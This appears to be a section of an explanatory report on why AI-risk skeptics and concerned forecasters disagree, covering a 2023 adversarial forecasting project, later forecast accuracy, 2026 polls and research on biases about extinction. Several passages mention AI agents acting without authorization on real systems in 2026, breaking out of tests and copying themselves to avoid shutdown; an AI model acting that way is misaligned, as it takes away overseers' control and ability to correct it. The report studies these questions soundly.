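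Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than the definition at the start of this report, because it excludes a world where AI systems permanently rule billions of people.

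| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

In percentage points the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group came down. In odds, the concerned median was about 333 times the skeptical one at the start and about 208 times at the end. On that scale the groups covered

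1 − ln 208 / ln 333 ≈ 0.08

or about a twelfth of the distance, which is less than the eighth that the Harvard newcomers would have covered.

Even this movement owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the same reason, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited something like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more was correcting a typing error.)

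The narrow definition explains only part of the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' median estimates were 32% and 1%.

The way the organizers chose the skeptics limits the result more than the small sample of 22 people does. The skeptics had already taken part in the tournament, and anyone it had convinced that the risk was well above 1% would not have qualified. The result is therefore weak evidence about how skeptics respond when they first hear the arguments. It does show that some well-informed people will not change their minds after a further 80 hours of debate.

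Open Philanthropy has long funded work on risks from AI, so a reader might suspect the project of leaning toward concern, and its preparation did. The organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and held three question-and-answer sessions for them with experts on AI risk. They describe no matching skeptical reading for the concerned group. This imbalance should have made the skeptics easier to persuade, but they were not persuaded. The project does not show whether the concerned participants would have lowered their risk estimates further after 80 hours with the best skeptical writing.

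### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that participants had not engaged with each other properly. To test this, they asked participants to name the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics listed the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless and instrumental convergence among the concerned side's arguments. The concerned participants said skeptics think that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. These are close to the reasons the skeptics themselves gave.

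The concerned group's own list began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version omits this claim. It matters which outcome requires the long chain of events, because multiplying more probabilities together gives a smaller number. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the point, so its omission may mean little.

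The researchers call their findings "moderate evidence" against the lack-of-exposure explanation, which seems right. They compared the lists themselves, whereas a stricter test would ask judges to guess which summaries of a view came from people who hold it. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without ever having found it persuasive. But if the lack-of-exposure explanation were correct, most of the gap should have closed once both sides knew the same arguments, and very little of it did.

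### What would change their minds by 2030?

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. A well-chosen forecasting question would show whether they did. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four.

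For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the rest. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her current estimate has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

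0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%

so *x*, her estimate if AI shows no such abilities, is about 15.7%.

The "value of information" of the crux is the amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove, on average. In information theory the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is zero for someone who is sure and highest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.500 today. It would be 0.593 at 28% and 0.434 at 15.7%, and the weighted average of those is 0.490. So she can expect the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty. That sounds feeble, but it would have put the question among the best ones for the concerned group.

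A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much learning the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two particular people's forecasts. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

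In principle a single question could do far better. Imagine one person at 1% and another at 40% who both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the economy, and in 2030 they would nearly agree about everything. The project turned up nothing of the kind. On the METR question, the median forecasts were:

| | Chance of the finding | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't |
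|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |

Whatever METR found, the groups would still be more than 20 percentage points apart. But percentage points understate how far the skeptics would move. If each row gave one person's estimates, the concerned person's odds would be about 295 times the skeptic's without the finding and 33 times with it, so the finding would close more than a third of the gap on the scale used above. The expected effect is small largely because the skeptics thought the finding very unlikely.

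A skeptic's current estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she sees a 20% chance of evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, she should already be at 0.2% or higher. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect to be persuaded that the risk is 1%, however open-minded she is.

The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their forecasts. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers became less worried and rise to 32% if they didn't, while the skeptics' median would stay at 0.10% either way. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. Each side would learn most from its own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind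 among people whose reasoning one trusts suggests that they have seen something new. Several often-debated developments, such as faster economic growth or AI that writes popular apps by itself, made little difference to either group.

These scores depend on how people picture an event. When people are asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the project with explaining disagreement better than other forecasting work, but its author could not use the cruxes to improve his own understanding of the world.

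### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups made surprisingly similar long-term forecasts, contrary to the third explanation, which was that their long-term expectations differed. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, at 30% among skeptics and 40% among the concerned. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

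Most of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. If a 30% risk were the same in every year of the thousand, the part before 2100 would be

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

and only some of that would be extinction or permanent collapse. The skeptics' low figures for this century and high figures for the millennium are compatible.

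For a forecaster trying to settle the dispute, the agreement may be only weak evidence, because people also give answers like 30% and 40% when they have very little idea.

Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and the question also combines outcomes as different as extinction and widespread misery.

The skeptics expected machines to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but expected people to remain in charge for another 350 years. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap between the two dates among the questions that need more research.

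The skeptics still took the danger seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. These participants rejected the concerned group's probability estimate but agreed with much of what it thought should be done.

### Trust in long arguments

The last explanation was that the two sides disagree about more than AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

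Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this means. One pointed out that it counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, it could be special pleading. Another suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument because it requires explaining why the past is a poor guide, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. The project did not test whether that distrust is justified.

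The participants largely agreed on what was in dispute but still disagreed about the risk from AI this century. We would expect this pattern from reasonable distrust, but bias on either side could also produce it. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people's beliefs came from explicit arguments, worldviews that are hard to put into words, or motives unrelated to the evidence.

### Do adversaries in other fields change their minds?

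*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and related fields. Asked whether either side had shifted its views, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

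By a similarly loose standard, the AI forecasters look no more stubborn. Six concerned participants and five skeptics, half of the total, moved at least slightly toward the other side. The comparison is rough, because the scholars were describing their own projects from memory, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished one. They also had an advantage over the forecasters. They could run an experiment together and look at the result, whereas the forecasters had no way to observe 2100. (Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, co-wrote both this survey and the report on the AI project.)

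### Which premises divide the two sides?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing the two sides together. For a September 2026 version, they used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises by type. They then matched optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, making 9,182 pairs, and identified the premises behind each pair that conflicted. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the other disagreements in the pair were resolved.

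| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts and causal claims make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but a much smaller share of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover if it went wrong. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can shape, while pessimists tend to see it as something whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers foresee.

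The small role of values is less informative than it looks, because no guest on either side argues for extinction, and a comparison of views about existential risk will therefore find few clashes over whether it is bad. People who think present harms deserve priority may differ in values from those concerned about existential risk without disputing its probability. The method also relies heavily on the models' judgment. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict.

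Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a difference of less than half a premise. Skeptics complain about long chains of reasoning, but if length alone were the problem, optimists would have almost as much reason to distrust their own arguments.

Koçak and colleagues expect some disagreements about forecasts to be settled with time, and disagreements about causes to narrow with more research. This is more promising for some disputes than for others, because researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve, but nobody can safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control of one.

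## Do events persuade people whom arguments did not?

Events might show whether people reject the arguments out of reasonable distrust or bias, which debate could not do. We would expect someone who distrusts theory to change her estimate once she can see what the theory predicted, but would not expect this of someone who is merely resistant. In a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggests that this kind of distrust may be the main reason machine-learning researchers disagree about AI risk. Some of them doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data.

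How far an event should move a skeptic depends on how much more likely the event was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose she puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1%, and then an AI agent breaks out of a test. If she thinks a breakout was 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% likely otherwise, her odds rise by a factor of 1.5, to a probability of about 1.5%. If she thinks it was only 5% likely otherwise, her odds rise by a factor of 18, to a probability of about 15%.

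A skeptic whose view hardly changes after an event may be stubborn, or she may have expected the event all along. To find out which, we need to know what she predicted before it happened. The skeptics in the 2023 project made some predictions of this kind. For example, they predicted that their median estimate would rise tenfold if testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

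### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance.

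Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
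| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A cautious estimate is that these outcomes favor the experts' expectations by about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the column averages. Multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models were improving in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts also forecast poorly, giving an average probability of about a quarter to things that happened.

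Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps the superforecasters were closer than the experts here because they expected less change in every field, which hurt them on AI. Overall, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed everything would stay the same, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

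The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants disagreed about the distant future, so other people can't settle the question by deferring to them. Neither skeptics nor concerned people can use the superforecasters' general record to show whether their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is right. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so people who foresaw AI progress in particular may still have been more worried.

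Better test scores mostly bear on the first premise of the basic argument, that people will build AI systems better than the best humans at the tasks that bring power. They provide little evidence about the goals such systems would have. But most of the disagreement in the 2023 project was about speed, and the median skeptic expected people to remain in charge until 2450. A superforecaster who had relied on slow progress had good reason to forecast earlier dates after seeing a result her group had given a 2.3% chance.

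### Superforecasters changed their minds about capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a survey that shows whether forecasters do this. *Introducing LEAP* describes the survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as a three-year project that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they are not directly comparable with the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

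The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average forecasts of panelists who answered the same question twice, first in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They forecast how much AI would have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

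| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organized debate between them. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of debate closed about a twelfth of the gap on existential catastrophe. The two figures measure different things on different scales, but they suggest that watching AI develop can move superforecasters further than arguing about it. Individual changes varied a lot, though. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

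By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on several questions. These are the medians, with the last row from a survey a month later:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
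| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

On May 8, while panelists were still answering, the testing organization METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. For this question, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in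 2047. The question concerns what panelists will agree on, and that could lag behind what exists. (The institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error over the framing of a similar question.)

### More capable, but more dangerous?

Panelists who expect AI to be very powerful are not necessarily afraid of it. In the spring survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

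The panel's next survey, which closed on June 10, asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Such a catastrophe need not be existential. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

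| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the median AI expert in the tournament gave a similar catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 experts were no more worried than that, even when they imagined AI advancing very fast. But the two groups contain different kinds of experts, so this doesn't show that worry has fallen.

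The experts' answers do show that beliefs about capabilities should affect their beliefs about catastrophe. If a panelist accepts the figures in the table, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her estimate for 2100 should be 4%. If new systems persuade her that the chance is 75%, her estimate should rise to 8%. Panelists on both sides agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

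But an alarming event can also make a catastrophe less likely. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI killed a tenth of humanity. Growing public attention had already reassured three of the concerned participants in 2023. Someone who becomes less worried after an accident may therefore be reasoning well if she can point to the precautions that followed.

### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

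In 2026, AI agents acted without authorization on real computer systems. These actions are much closer to what the concerned side predicted than a high score on a mathematics test is, because the basic argument's third premise is that AI systems will have goals that conflict with what humans want. They still fall short of the finding the 2023 skeptics considered, because breaking into a computer does not by itself show that a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

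The expert panel has not yet measured the effect of the summer's incidents. Its tenth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from June 16 to July 7, before the incidents became public, and asked about benefits such as longer lives. The remaining evidence comes from polls of the general public, and those that repeated a question found little immediate change.

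The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten. August was also a poor baseline because some of the incidents were already public.

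These questions are about AI in general, and someone could revise her view of extinction without changing her answers to them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers extinction directly. Between 2023 and the late summer of 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov (2025) had already found an increase in concern that year, before the incidents. Conservatives lived through the same events, so the events alone can't explain why only liberals became more concerned. Each group may have followed its own politicians and news sources, or different people may now call themselves liberal.

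Another problem is that YouGov asks how concerned people are, and people can be very concerned about an outcome either because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely. A skeptic who puts the chance at 0.1% could honestly give the same answer as someone who puts it at 50%.

An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos covered a danger people have already seen, AI hacking into secure systems, and one they have to infer, human extinction. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of hacking, including majorities of both parties' supporters. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). This is roughly what we would expect if people accept a danger once it has appeared but disagree about where it leads. But without an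 earlier poll with the same questions, we can't tell whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

A different poll is a poor substitute for the missing baseline. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The 33% figure is the share of all adults who said "high risk", so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that wording matters a good deal, especially whether people can choose a middle answer. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) offered a middle answer, which 37% of Americans chose, while 9% said they were more excited than concerned. The October poll asked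 whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% said it was good.

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Many people had apparently accepted something like the concerned side's conclusion before the incidents, but it had little effect on their political priorities. A change in those priorities might be a better sign that an event affected people than a change in the probability they report.

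Each of these polls questioned a new sample of a public that was already fairly worried, so none of them tracked individual skeptics. They were also taken while researchers were resigning and AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news about those calls. Even a large rise in concern could therefore have come from the experts' warnings rather than from what the agents did. A proper test would ask the same skeptics the same questions before and after an incident, then ask any who had changed their minds why.

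### Should a skeptic have moved already?

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that skeptics can be mistaken to wait for real evidence before they worry. He noticed that many people became more worried after trying GPT-4 in 2023. That made sense if GPT-4 was better than they had expected. But anyone who had expected a model that good learned little from its arrival, and should have been about as worried beforehand.

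The reasoning depends on the rule, familiar from the 2023 project, that today's estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates a person might hold later. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 50% chance that future AI systems will lead her to put the risk at 20%, and a 50% chance that she will dismiss it completely. Her estimate now should be

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

If she says 1% today, her estimates are inconsistent. To keep the 1%, she would have to put the chance of the alarming evidence appearing at only 5%.

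The rule also limits how far anyone can expect to move. Let *p* be her estimate now and *q* the chance that it will later be *x* times as high. Those cases alone contribute *q* × *x* × *p* to the average, which can't exceed *p*, so *q* is at most 1/*x*. Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at about one in five million. At that level, the chance of ever seeing evidence that raises the estimate to 0.2% can be at most one in 10,000. (Thorstad has since called his number too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.)

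The skeptic's natural reply is that the alarming events may never come. This is a good reply if she really thinks them unlikely, because the average already takes that into account. The 2023 skeptics seem to have been consistent in this way. They gave a 1% chance to the finding that would have raised their estimate to 1%, and stayed at 0.10% otherwise. Treating their medians as one person's views gives

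0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10% ≈ 0.11%

which is close to their final estimate of 0.12%. If they were wrong, the error was in the numbers they started from. The tournament gives some reason to doubt the 1%, since superforecasters had already given low probabilities to AI developments that occurred. But suppose we replace it with the concerned group's 25%. The skeptics' estimate would then rise only to about 0.33%, which is still far below the concerned group's 20%. Most of the disagreement is about what such a finding would mean, and much less about whether it will happen.

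If a skeptic about AI risk is right, most new evidence should reassure her, so growing steadily more worried is usually a warning sign. Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying the river is safe a mile before the place where the waterfall would be. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, although you still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who expects AGI to arrive and probably be safe can expect to become a little more worried as it approaches, but raising her estimate of the danger to 50% would need further evidence.

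Carlsmith also asks whether people should trust their future fears. A nervous flyer knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but this gives her no reason to raise her estimate today. A skeptic could say the same about the alarm that would follow an AI accident. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen how things turned out. His view is more convincing when the fear comes from new information than when it comes only from being close to the danger. He adds that if his future self is calmer, he should take that seriously too.

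The same limits apply to people who are already worried about AI risk. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. Carlsmith recalls a worried person in 2018 who would let observations increase their concern but would let only abstract arguments reduce it. If dangerous behavior in AI systems should raise estimates of the risk, then its absence in systems where worried people expected it should lower them.

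Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't defend an old probability estimate just to be consistent. Real people don't have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might later believe, and a very small number is often little more than a guess. If someone who once said 0.00002% sees new evidence and now finds 20% reasonable, he thinks she should admit the mistake and say 20%, even though her old estimate implied that she would almost certainly never reach that number.

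## Is the rejection, or the concern, a product of bias?

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yampolskiy (2021), by contrast, compares doubts about AI risk with climate change denial in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He blames them on ignorance of the literature, financial interest, optimism and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information in favor of what one already believes).

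Yampolskiy describes these causes but does not measure them. He also lists the objection that most AI researchers are not worried under "biased objections", although it is a factual claim that a survey can check. But he says people who doubt the danger of future superintelligence deserve the milder name of skeptics, because the evidence about systems that don't yet exist is weaker.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) gives the accusation a firmer basis. The chapter, published in a book in 2008, collects experiments on predictable errors in judgment and suggests how these errors might lead people to neglect the danger of extinction. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk itself. Psychologists have since run a few, though hardly any concern AI specifically.

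### Can people grasp how bad extinction would be?

Scope neglect is the failure to care much more about a problem when it is much larger. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average. The average was $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by a tenth. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Researchers found a similar pattern with human lives, where people offered only about four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when it was described as 600 times as deadly.

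If people respond to extinction this way, they may feel little more about eight billion deaths than about one million. That would distort their view of how bad extinction is without necessarily changing how likely they think it is. Scope neglect could therefore explain why someone accepts a 1% risk and does nothing about it, but it doesn't explain why someone else puts the risk at 0.1%.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how bad people think extinction would be. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Choosing the second difference means regarding extinction as uniquely bad,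 presumably because it also destroys humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the thought experiment, chose the second but expected most people to choose the first.

Some participants received altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table shows how many participants regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

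| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

(The American result for sterility could be due to chance.)

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term, and that more careful reflection might lead more of them to see extinction as uniquely bad. In support, they found that participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to hold that view. But besides asking people to reflect, the reminder gave them the main argument for that view, which is that humanity could have a long future if it survived and would have none if it didn't. Participants might have moved the other way if they had instead been reminded that people who never exist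 can't miss the lives they would have had.

With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so the common answer is correct for someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting the suspected errors would change people's priorities. The median American in the first study put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's highest priority, so disbelief was not the main obstacle.

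In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Then they answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for the world from 20% to 9.5%. Counting lives alone would justify a much larger drop. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who would give top priority to a 1% risk to the city should do the same for a risk to the world of about one in 800,000. Despite their lower threshold, these participants were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other present problems.

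In another experiment, some participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions. They had the same priorities as people without the training, though their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower (5% compared with 12%). Perhaps they couldn't apply what they had learned to extinction, or perhaps their priorities were never the result of a calculation. Two attempts to correct people's reasoning about the stakes have therefore failed to make extinction a higher priority. The questions covered extinction from any cause, so the same experiments on AI might turn out differently.

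### Does a safe past make people complacent?

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call availability. In a study Yudkowsky cites, people thought homicide killed more Americans than diabetes, though diabetes killed more. A later study found that such errors closely followed how often newspapers reported each cause of death. Yudkowsky adds that people on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so he expects people to underestimate the risk.

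Experience can also change how much weight people give to a known kind of risk. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed a payoff drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

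One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among the students who had read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss. Only 28% of those who had learned from the buttons did so. The rest preferred to gamble on avoiding the large loss. Much of the reason was that they had seen so little. The median student made about seven draws from each gamble, and the chance of seeing no 10% event in seven draws is

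0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss whether these small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. The answer hardly matters for human extinction, because no one's sample includes a case of it.

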